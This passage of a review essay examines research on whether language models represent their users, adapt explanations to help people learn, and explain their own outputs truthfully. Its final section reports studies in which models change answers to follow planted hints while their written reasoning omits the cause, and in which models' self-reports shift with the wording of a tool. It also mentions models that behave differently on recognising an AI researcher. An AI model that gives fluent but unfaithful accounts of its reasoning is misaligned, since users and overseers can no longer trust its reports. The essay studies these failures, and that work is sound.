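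share of the gap recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, the reading probe recovers (0.94 − 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, of the gap between its floor and the ceiling. For education, the ratio is below zero. These ratios are unstable because the gaps are so narrow, and every reading probe scores within the margin of error of its floor.

The conversations made the task easy because GPT-3.5 and the Llama chatbot were playing people whose age or income was supposed to show. For example, a simulated child who often mentions homework is easy to identify as a child.

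High accuracy on these conversations therefore doesn't show that the chatbot has a user model, though it may still have one. A chatbot with a perfect representation of its users would also have scored about 0.98, because there was almost no room above the floor. Garg concludes that the accuracies can "neither establish nor rule out" an internal representation of the user's attributes.

Some probes do outperform classifiers that see only the wording. Garg applied the same method to probes that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations reached 0.97, while the wording classifier was at chance, with 0.49. A similar test might work for user attributes. Garg's word-count classifiers were less accurate, at 0.76 to 0.90, when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on the Llama chatbot's. A probe that stayed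 near 0.98 across that change would be much better evidence that the model represents the user.

Garg's analysis doesn't test whether the model uses what a probe reads, so it also doesn't challenge the steering result, in which the chatbot stopped offering direct flights after Chen, Wu and colleagues changed its activations. But if a probe has learned to detect talk of tight budgets, pushing the activations in that direction might produce budget-minded replies without the chatbot representing any particular person as poor. Better evidence would come from conversations that don't mention the attribute, and from a test of what the model assumes about its user.

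### Beliefs revealed by follow-up questions

In November 2025, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, published a method that starts from the model's assumptions about the user. Their paper, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, it would have given the rate for the yen. The model's next reply depends on its assumption that the user is French, even if she is a tourist from Leeds. The paper calls such an assumption a *revealed belief*. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model computes and acts on.

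To measure a revealed belief, they add several follow-up questions to copies of the same conversation, choosing questions whose answers depend on the attribute. For nationality, one such question is where to renew a driving licence. A second language model reads each reply and picks the nationality that the reply presupposes, or "none of the above". The revealed belief is the average of these picks.

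They then built a training set covering 80 attributes, from marital status to how often a person exercises. Each example pairs an instruction that states or hints at an attribute with a user's question to which the attribute is relevant. In one example, the instruction states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept a pair only if the model's reply revealed the right attribute, and did so more strongly than its reply without the instruction. They added the second condition because models have defaults, such as assuming that the user is American. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, they kept 78,964 of 399,232 pairs, about a fifth. Some of the rejected pairs were poor examples, but the low share suggests that a model often has information about its user that its reply doesn't reveal.

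With these examples, Choi and colleagues trained a *decoder*, a copy of the same language model that takes in activations and answers questions about them in English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" During training it received activations only from the user's question, never from the instruction containing the hint. So it had to recover "exercises monthly" from the activations the model computed while reading a question about calories. This partly answers the objection about wording. The question doesn't give the attribute away, so the decoder could succeed only if the model had carried the information forward from the instruction.

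The harder test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, with a survey of each person's demographics. The decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly and about 50 per cent for random guessing. It agreed with the model's revealed belief much more often, in 73 per cent of cases, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on the survey answers did. So the decoder mostly recovers what the model assumes about the user, and the model is often wrong. A probe trained to predict who users really are will miss some of these mistakes, which are what a user would most want to know about.

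The 73 per cent figure covers only one attribute, gender, in one small model. When Choi and colleagues asked the model for a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two requests that avoided such a strong bias, for an imaginary Wikipedia fact box and an imaginary obituary, and kept only conversations where both gave the same gender. They found no usable requests for other attributes, or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. A belief that changes with the question is less reliable than an entry in a stored profile. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which trains a different kind of decoder on the Transluce data, describes labels obtained this way as noisy.

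With the 70B model, the decoder matched the surveyed gender 47 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for open-ended questions to the model and 6 per cent for multiple-choice questions. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. That may be right, but 47 per cent is no better than chance, so the gap probably arises because the larger model tends not to state a stranger's gender.

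The researchers also used the decoder for steering. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder's output changed from "female" to "male", then checked whether the original model's replies changed too. They did this with two decoders that were about equally accurate. Steering with the decoder that used activations from every layer of the network mostly changed the replies to match. Steering with the other, which used a single middle layer, changed the decoder's output but had much less effect on the model's behaviour. A decoder can therefore read a belief accurately from activations that have little influence on the reply.

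The researchers also traced which units in the network led the model to assume that a simulated user came from France, India or South Korea, based on clues such as needing a bowl of kimchi stew to start the day. Turning up the 14 units for France made the model more likely to fill in "France" as the user's country. The decoder's answer changed too, although its training had included nothing of this kind. This is the study's best evidence that the decoder was tracking something the model itself relies on.

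### Reading and rewriting the user model

The Transluce decoder is a whole language model, so it is hard to know what it picks up on. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, published in September, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two grids of numbers instead. They look for one short list of numbers that contains what the model assumes about its user, where they can both read and change those assumptions.

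The researchers first record those assumptions. After each conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user and note the probability it gives each option. They average the results over different wordings and option orders. Then they take two copies of the model, a "teacher" and a "student", and leave both unchanged.

The teacher reads the conversation. At one layer, after the last word, its activations form a list *h* of 4,096 numbers. A *read map*, the grid A, compresses them to 128:

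v = A × h

The student never sees the conversation. It gets only a question about the user, such as which income group she belongs to. A *write map*, the grid B, expands the 128 numbers again and adds them to the student's activations:

new student activations = old student activations + B × v

Training adjusts A and B until the student, which has only *v* to go on, gives the same answers as the model that read the conversation. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *b* is the probability that the original model gives to an option and *b̂* is the student's, then

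KL divergence = the sum over all options of b × ln(b ÷ b̂)

The divergence is zero when the student and the model give the same probabilities. Suppose the applicant has written about her overdraft, and the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to low, middle and high income. An untrained student might give each a third. The divergence is then 0.6 × ln(1.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.3), or about 0.20. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The calculation uses no labels about real users, so the method recovers the model's estimate of the applicant's income, whether or not that estimate is correct.

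Holmov and colleagues trained the maps on about 58,000 texts, of which 27,000 were real conversations with chatbots and 31,000 were adversarial prompts, written to get a model to misbehave. They used three open models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

On Llama, probes predicted the model's own answers almost as well from the 128 numbers as from the full activations, with macro-F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.70. Probes given random numbers scored 0.32. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers the same weight as common ones.

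The effect was larger for writing. To make the model treat a male user as female, the researchers took the average *v* for users the model took to be female, subtracted the average for those it took to be male, and added the difference through the write map. Such interventions flipped 78 per cent of Llama's answers about the target attribute. Steering the full activations in the usual way flipped 21 per cent, and a random change of the same size flipped 13 per cent. The advantage was smaller in the other models, at 51 against 38 per cent for Qwen and 44 against 21 per cent for OLMo.

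The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the write map was trained to change answers to these multiple-choice questions and the evaluation counted how many such answers changed. Ordinary steering was not trained for this. For free text, the researchers give examples instead of rates, such as the model suggesting cheaper travel options after they changed the inferred income from middle to low. They also found that the intent a model attributes to its user affects its safety behaviour.

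When the researchers targeted one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other twelve also flipped 37 per cent of the time on average. If the bank's engineers in effect told the assistant that the applicant was poor, they might also change its answers about her education or mood. Perhaps the model links these attributes, as people often do. Either way, the 128 numbers do not represent each attribute separately.

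Earlier work often studied user models by having the user state an attribute outright. Holmov and colleagues also tested this method, putting sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of ordinary requests and training probes on the resulting activations. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on similar statements they had not seen, but only 0.43 when used to predict what the model had inferred in natural conversations, where chance is 0.34. For Qwen and OLMo, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.39 and 0.40 respectively. Probes trained on the model's inferences from natural conversations did far better at predicting those inferences, scoring 0.70 on Llama, and they also scored 0.72 on the explicit statements.

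Part of the drop may come from the change of format, since a one-line request differs greatly from a long chat. The labels also differ, because one test uses what the user declared and the other uses what the model concluded. Even so, the result is consistent with Garg's, though it comes from the opposite direction. A probe can be nearly perfect on users who state the trait it looks for and almost useless on those who don't, and few loan applicants start by stating their socioeconomic status.

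### Stereotypes and the default user

When users don't describe themselves, models guess their traits from associations. Adapting a reply to these unstated traits is called *implicit personalisation*. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) set out to separate what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They object that the 2024 conversations mixed the two, because the models playing the users filled the dialogue with stereotypes.

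The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user either introduces herself neutrally or states an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, as in "Hello I am a 16-year-old". She then makes six rounds of small requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread and water, or stereotypical of some group, such as beer for men or trips to the mall for teenagers. Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 generated the replies. At four points in each conversation, the researchers checked what the model had inferred about the user's identity, using probes, direct and indirect questions, and a measure of how improbable each possible answer was under the model.

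The models mostly retained what users had told them. After six rounds of neutral talk, they still assigned the highest probability to the stated socioeconomic status in at least 99 per cent of conversations. They retained gender less reliably, and for Gemma the figure fell to 69 per cent. The measures sometimes disagreed. By the end, probes read the stated age from OLMo correctly only 67 per cent of the time, although the model still assigned the highest probability to the right age group in about 90 per cent of conversations. Anyone reporting what a model "believes" about a user therefore has to specify how they measured it.

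When users didn't state their identity, all three models inferred demographics from the stereotypical items, especially gender and race. For some groups, they did so even when the user had said otherwise. In one conversation, a user says he is a man and then talks about designing clothes, and Gemma infers that he is a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues were able to counter this by steering the models' activations towards the user's stated identity.

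An assistant that explains loan decisions could go wrong in the same way. An applicant might say that she is an accountant and then ask how to cut her grocery bill. If the second message outweighs the first, she will get an explanation meant for someone with no knowledge of accounting. This is only a possibility, because no experiment here tested professions or expertise in this way. But the finding about gender shows that telling a model who you are does not guarantee that it will represent you that way.

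When models have even less information about a user, they default to a typical one. Holmov and colleagues found that the 128-number lists for different users are very similar, with only about 20 per cent of each list specific to the individual. The average of all the lists, when decoded, described a man from Europe with a middle income, no politics, a neutral mood and good intentions, though the models were confident only about the intentions. The researchers think this default probably reflects the conversations they used.

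In 94 per cent of conversations, Llama inferred that the user had been to university. Nobody checked whether the people in the collection had, so this may have been a fair guess. But if the bank's assistant makes the same assumption, an applicant who left school at sixteen will get an explanation written for a graduate until she says something to correct it.

### What an explanation would need

Fairly small language models form assumptions about their users in ordinary conversation, and changing those assumptions can change the reply. The evidence for this no longer depends on the 2024 accuracies. But most of it concerns demographics, and a person's age or gender matters little in any of the theories of explanation. An explanation that fits the rejected applicant has to take into account that she has never heard of a thin file, that she wants to apply again, and that she thinks her eleven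 years of rent count as credit history.

Demographics offer only indirect evidence about such things. Many people of her age and income know that rent does not count. What she has already said is likely to be a better guide. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) compares the two kinds of evidence using eleven years of votes from Debate.org. A model has to predict a person's stance on an issue either from demographics or from the person's stances on other issues.

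Some of the attributes Holmov and colleagues studied are closer to what an explainer would want to know, such as how sophisticated the user's reasoning is, whether she wants the truth or confirmation, what kind of evidence she prefers and how far she trusts AI. Editing the inferred sophistication flipped essentially all of Llama's answers about it, and 55 to 60 per cent of the other models' answers. So these models have something like an estimate of how sophisticated their user's reasoning is.

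The estimates are crude, however. In all three models, the change that turned a sceptical user into a trusting one was nearly the same as the change that turned an adversarial user into a well-meaning one. The changes from hostile to conversational and from low to high tolerance for AI errors also had nearly the same direction. The average similarity among the four was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical direction. The assistant might therefore represent an applicant who doubts its rating much as it represents someone trying to abuse it. More than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts, which may have exaggerated the overlap. Still, an explainer should respond to doubt with reasons, and it can't do that reliably if it doesn't distinguish doubt from bad intent.

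MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a chatbot. When models explained political topics, having a record of the user's earlier conversations made them mirror the user's views more, but only where they could infer those views accurately. Users' actual beliefs therefore affected explanations in real use, without a researcher scripting a statement of those beliefs, though the effect was unwelcome. Political views are also broad and show up in much of what a person writes, whereas the applicant's mistake about rent may appear in only one message.

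Larger models may represent their users much more specifically than the small models whose internals researchers usually study. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that models can identify some authors from writing style alone, and that some models describe their own behaviour with less confidence when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. However, recognising a well-known writer is different from working out what an unknown applicant has misunderstood.

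A user's knowledge also changes during a conversation, ideally because of it. Once the applicant has learned that rent does not count, the assistant should stop telling her so. Researchers have long studied whether models can keep track of what someone believes, but the work on model internals has mostly used stories about third parties, such as one in which Sally thinks the ball is in the basket after somebody has moved it. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) studies multi-turn conversations in which the user holds the mistaken belief. It looks for that belief in the model's activations and tests whether changing it there has any effect. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* switches users halfway through a conversation and measures how quickly the model revises its estimate of the user's age.

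Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, propose a test that needs no access to activations. After the model replies as the assistant, they have it write the user's next message. If the model has some grasp of the person it is talking to, that message should follow from the exchange. In the loan case, it might write "But what about my rent?" after an explanation that ignored the applicant's mistake, and something else after one that corrected it.

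To explain itself, a system must also represent what users believe about it, because the misconceptions that matter most are about the system itself. The applicant may think that the assistant looked at her salary, or that a person read the file. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling such beliefs for a different purpose, which is to interpret human feedback correctly. People who rate an AI system's work may misunderstand what it did, and this distorts their ratings. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper suggests that the internal representations of large models might be used to model these beliefs.

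The Transluce method could in principle be extended to all of this, because Choi and colleagues define a user attribute broadly enough to include technical proficiency or knowledge of a particular fact. A researcher could write two versions of the applicant's conversation, one in which she thinks rent counts and one in which she knows it doesn't, and end both with "What should I do before I apply again?" An assistant that represents the misconception would correct it in the first version and omit the correction in the second. The researcher could then edit the activations and see whether the correction disappears.

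Such an experiment would have to avoid the flaw in the 2024 conversations. If the first applicant writes "my rent should count", a simple word counter could tell the two apart. A better test would have her merely ask which of her landlords the bank would like to phone.

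## Whether models adapt explanations so that people learn more

Suppose the experiment about rent showed that the assistant represents the applicant's misconception. This would help her only if the assistant also used that information to explain its rating better. "Better" could mean a change of style, such as shorter sentences and no jargon. It could mean that the assistant correctly diagnoses that she is wrong about rent but right about income. Or it could mean that she learns more, which she could show by answering questions correctly afterwards. A change of style requires no diagnosis, and she might learn nothing even if the diagnosis is correct.

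*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching in 77 of them, for instance by rating the tutor's replies. Only 20 studies included an explicit estimate of the learner's state, and 14 used that estimate to choose what the tutor did next. Ten measured whether people learned, and one of those tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material. Many of the other studies did not set out to measure learning, so these counts are not failure rates. Still, most claims about adaptive tutors rest on evaluations of the teaching rather than measurements of learning.

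Even changes of style can be hard to sustain. The review cites a study in which models tutoring Spanish drifted from their assigned proficiency level as the conversation went on. On diagnosis, *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) compared language models with older tutoring programs, whose developers had written the teaching rules by hand. The best model tested "only marginally approximated" the older programs' adaptivity. Newer models may do better than those in this April 2025 study.

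### Telling a model to adapt

An explanation is *co-constructive* if the explainer and the listener build it together. The explainer *monitors* the listener by asking questions to find out what she understands, and *scaffolds* by adjusting the explanation and the amount of help accordingly. For example, the assistant would be monitoring if it asked the applicant what she thinks counts as credit history, and scaffolding if it then started its explanation with rent because of her answer.

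Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether a language model would adapt its explanations when told to. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, without further training, and compared two sets of instructions. The basic instructions told it to act as an explainer in a chat. The enhanced instructions defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to apply both without saying so.

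Participants chatted with one of the two versions for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle. They had to learn until they felt able to explain the topic to someone else. The researchers kept 277 of the 300 people who finished.

The participants rated their understanding before and after the chat. They then answered 14 questions that tested comprehension and five that tested *enabledness*, the ability to use what they had learned. For the rejected applicant, comprehension would include knowing that her credit history was too short, and enabledness would include choosing a sensible next step.

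| Average result | Basic instructions | Enhanced instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How co-constructive the model seemed (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Own understanding before the chat (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Own understanding after the chat (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness questions correct | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Only the difference in the first row of this table was statistically significant between the two versions. With the enhanced instructions, the model asked more questions to check what people knew, and participants sent more messages (9.3 on average, compared with 8.2) and explained things themselves more often. Participants noticed that the model was more co-constructive, but they didn't understand the topic any better.

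One reason may be that the model did not scaffold reliably. In 14 of the enhanced conversations, a participant signalled that they had not understood. The researchers compared the model's explanations before and after that point using the Gunning fog index, which rises with longer sentences and longer words. The explanations became about 15 per cent simpler for sleep and 14 per cent simpler for black holes, but 38 per cent more complex for Quarto. Fourteen conversations is a very small sample, and a readability index measures only style, not whether the model worked out what the person had missed.

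With the enhanced instructions, more people also did very well on comprehension and more did badly. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that co-constructive behaviour helped some participants. If it did, it probably lowered others' scores by about as much, since the average hardly changed.

Also, both versions of the explainer could read the whole conversation and respond to it, so the result shows only that telling this model to adapt added little to whatever it already did. Measuring how much adapting helps would require a fixed explanation as the baseline.

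### Explaining the mistake someone made

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) included such a baseline in *Turning Errors into Successes*. They recruited 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a simple problem in which a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river and needs no fence along the river. A correct answer is x + 2y = 200. The participants then practised on three related problems, about fences with a gate, with internal dividers, and with materials at different prices.

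The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of feedback:

- **Correct answer:** the participant saw the right equation and nothing else.
- **Generic explanation:** the participant also saw a prewritten explanation and a diagram, which were the same for everyone.
- **Personalised explanation:** after a mistake, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash added two or three sentences about that person's error.
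- **Socratic tutoring:** Gemini withheld the answer and asked guiding questions, giving the solution only if the participant had not found it after six replies.

The personalised explanations contained a diagnosis, such as a missing term or a wrong coefficient, but they had no detectable benefit over the generic explanation on any part of the final test. Neither kind of explanation reliably beat showing the correct answer alone. Yet people who received an explanation or tutoring rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the answer did. If the bank judged its assistant by customer ratings, it could easily pay for explanations that don't help customers learn more.

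Asher and colleagues point out that the personalised sentences were added to the generic explanation, so they may have been redundant or given people too much to read. A personalised explanation that replaced the generic one might have done better. Still, the result gives a bank that already has a good standard letter little reason to add a paragraph about each applicant's particular misunderstanding, because the experiment tested much the same choice.

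Participants who received Socratic tutoring scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practised problems, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people). The researchers had predicted no benefit. The evidence is not strong, as the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The tutored group did no better on a problem like the original river fence, or on a challenge problem that combined several features. Tutoring took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the explanations, although participants found it less frustrating.

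One conversation gives an example of good diagnosis. A participant working on the fence problem with a ten-foot gate removed an entire side from the equation. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just ten feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation. Across the experiment, the tutor led people to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors.

It's unclear how much of the benefit came from fitting the questions to each person. The Socratic group also got more practice and more time on each problem, and no group received a fixed series of guiding questions. A script that asked everyone about the plain rectangle first and the gate second might have worked just as well, without any user model. Participants who resolved more of their errors learned more, but they may have been more able to begin with.

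*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises another trial, which compared adaptive feedback with a fixed text. In the trial, 269 trainee teachers in Germany reasoned about a fictional teacher's recommendation for a student. Some received feedback from GPT-4 on their own answer, and the rest received the same expert-written text, which explained the correct decision and several ways to justify it. The GPT-4 group found the feedback more useful and interesting, spent more time on each word of it, and wrote longer texts in the next task. These are signs of engagement, but the longer texts may not have been better reasoned. The two kinds of feedback also had different authors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the feedback.

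### Choosing what to teach next

Kim and colleagues base part of their case for tailoring on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the *zone of proximal development*, the tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance. She learns little from easier tasks and cannot do harder ones even with help. The zone differs between people and shifts as they learn, so a teacher needs up-to-date knowledge of the learner to find it. Kim and colleagues expect that a language model with a precise user model could find the zone.

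The best human evidence for something like this comes from a school programming course in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a platform where students solved Python problems with a chatbot available to help. The software estimated how well each student performed at the start of a topic, how quickly they learned, and the highest level they could reach by practising. Nobody can observe these directly, so the software kept many possible combinations of values, each with a probability, and updated the probabilities after every problem.

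Students rarely solved a coding problem on the first try, often because of a typing slip, so the program needed better evidence than whether an answer was right. A language model estimated how many serious attempts a student had made and judged how productively the student had used the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does counted as more productive than asking for the answer. The program then simulated many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, picked the sequence with the best predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it. After the student solved that problem, the program repeated the process with updated estimates.

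Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students at ten high schools to this adaptive sequence or to a fixed one that went from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot. After five months, they took a written exam without digital devices. Among the 770 students analysed, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Nearly all of the benefit went to beginners, who gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.01.

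Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for almost the whole gain. That explanation is less certain than the gain itself, because the researchers did not randomly assign how hard students worked.

User modelling succeeded here. Software that kept an explicit, regularly updated estimate of each person's knowledge helped people learn more, and the gain was still there when they worked without the software. But the program used that estimate to choose problems, not to explain them. The equivalent for the loan officer would be an assistant that chose which past application to show him next based on which ratings he had mispredicted so far. The trial offers no evidence that rewording explanations for each person would have a similar effect.

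### Practising on simulated students

Trials like the one in Taipei take months, so researchers have looked for learners that are quicker to test. In 2023, Saha and colleagues had a teacher model explain things to a weaker student model, using an estimate of what would help the student. Researchers now also use simulated students to train tutors. Adak and colleagues describe a method that rewards a tutor partly for how likely a model of the student is to answer the next question correctly after the tutor's reply. Another project trained a tutor in simulated conversations and found that rewarding immediate success made it give away more solutions, which students can copy without learning how to do the task.

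Simulated students can also be too easy to teach. Some simulate confusion about material the underlying model has already learned. Teachers who reviewed simulated students found them unrealistically attentive, and comparisons with real learners have found that simulated students make different errors and learn differently. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people, where appropriate, to evaluate agentic interpretability. An assistant that did well on such a test might have learned to explain ratings only to an applicant who reads every word and always says what she hasn't understood.

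Real learners can be much less forthcoming. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Students engaged with the tutor in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Most of their messages were one or two words long, or clicks on suggested prompts. Even a tutor that is good at diagnosis can't infer much from such messages. The applicant, too, may just type "ok" and leave after reading that her credit history is too short.

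### Teaching people a machine's concepts

A tutor usually explains ideas that some people already know. Kim and colleagues are more interested in ideas that only the machine has. Their main precedent is a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

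AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, such as gaining space. They recorded its activations along the continuation it chose and along worse ones that it had considered. Then they looked for a list of numbers, *v*, that told them apart:

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected), at every step,

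where *z* stands for the activations and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The total is a score for how strongly the concept is present. Among all the lists that satisfy the condition, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

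This produced far too many candidates, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether each concept was teachable by training a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, on positions that exemplified the concept and then testing it on new ones. They kept only concepts where the student had initially chosen the same move as the teacher less than 20 per cent of the time, which ruled out 97.6 per cent of them. They then checked for novelty by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

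The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
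| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In total, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to g5, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn left a weakness near the enemy king. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster had solved no puzzles on that concept before the teaching, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards. With another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a later one.

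The study had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the improvement might come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. Their test on the weaker version of AlphaZero did include a comparison, in which a student trained on a concept's positions improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The evidence that the concepts can be taught is therefore stronger for machines than for people.

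The researchers did not tailor the teaching, either. They did not model what each player knew, and they assigned concepts at random. They mention the zone of proximal development only to suggest that AlphaZero's concepts may fall within it for players this strong. In effect, they chose learners to suit the material. Kim and colleagues propose a chess tutor that would adapt the material to the learner, but it is still hypothetical. If the study's gains are real, they show that some experts can learn from a system that has no information about them.

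The players also received no explanation in words. Kim and colleagues hope that new words for machine concepts could make such explanations possible by giving people and models a way to talk about those concepts. Hewitt and colleagues trained new words to produce target behaviours in Gemma, a small Google model, and tested how well Gemma's own descriptions of the words reproduced those behaviours. On average, the trained words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the target behaviour. Longer descriptions closed 83 per cent, though a stronger model, Gemini, had condensed them from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. The best single-word synonyms closed only 39 per cent.

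Some of the synonyms would be useless to a person. Gemma had learned a new word that made it answer in one sentence, and when the researchers asked for synonyms, it gave "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call this a *machine-only synonym*. A person told that the new word means "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it produces short answers. The researchers tested whether descriptions work on a model, and their main experiments involved no human learners, so it remains unknown whether such words help people understand a machine's concepts.

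### When the system is the topic

A model that tutors well has abilities the loan assistant would also need. It can notice that a learner has subtracted a whole side instead of ten feet, ask a question that exposes the mistake, and choose a suitable next problem. An assistant with these abilities would be more likely to discover that the applicant is counting her rent as credit history. A model that couldn't do this for a problem about fences would probably also fail when explaining credit ratings.

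But the fencing tutor's instructions included the correct equation and a prewritten explanation, and its task was to get the participant from the wrong answer to the right one. Nobody can give the loan assistant a correct explanation of why it produced a rating, and success at teaching equations is no evidence that the assistant already has one.

People can also do well on a test of learning when the explanation they learned is false. If the assistant told the applicant that her rating came from her short credit history, when it really came from her postcode, she could still get full marks in a quiz about her credit history. The chess study avoided this problem by checking the players' answers against the moves AlphaZero chose. A test of self-explanation likewise has to compare what the applicant has learned with what the assistant does.

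## Whether a model's account of itself is true

Suppose the bank's assistant tells the applicant that it rated her as high-risk because her credit history is short. Anyone who can run the assistant can check this by submitting the same application with ten years of credit history and seeing whether the rating changes. Most research on the faithfulness of self-explanations uses some version of this check, usually without tailoring the explanations to a particular user. That is a sensible place to start, because an assistant can't explain its rating truthfully to the applicant if it can't do so for anyone.

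### Why a fluent account can be false

A language model explains its own answer the same way it writes anything else, by choosing words that fit the text so far. "The credit history is short" fits a refused loan well, even if the length of the credit history had no effect on the model's rating. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that neither learning from text nor training on human preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

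Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They had models write out their reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*). They also added something to the prompt that pushed the models towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is (A). The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning often didn't mention the cause.

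Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found similar omissions in models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, and models sometimes changed their answers to follow a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) concludes from this and related work that reasoning models are more faithful than others but could still improve.

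In a hint experiment, the researchers know one real cause of the answer because they put it there. They could test the loan assistant the same way, by adding a note to the file that says "probably high-risk" and checking whether the explanation mentions it. This only works if the model follows the note, so such tests become less useful as models get harder to sway. A model that ignores hints may still give false reasons for its ordinary answers. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

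Models' reports about their own state can also depend on the wording around them. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 a task that was secretly impossible. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with each action. In some runs, they could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and resetting the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

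After using this tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded at the task. A tool described only as checking the system's status produced smaller drops. The first tool's description produced the full effect even when paired with a neutral message. In two of the four models, the effect persisted after they were explicitly told to ignore such language and report only on progress.

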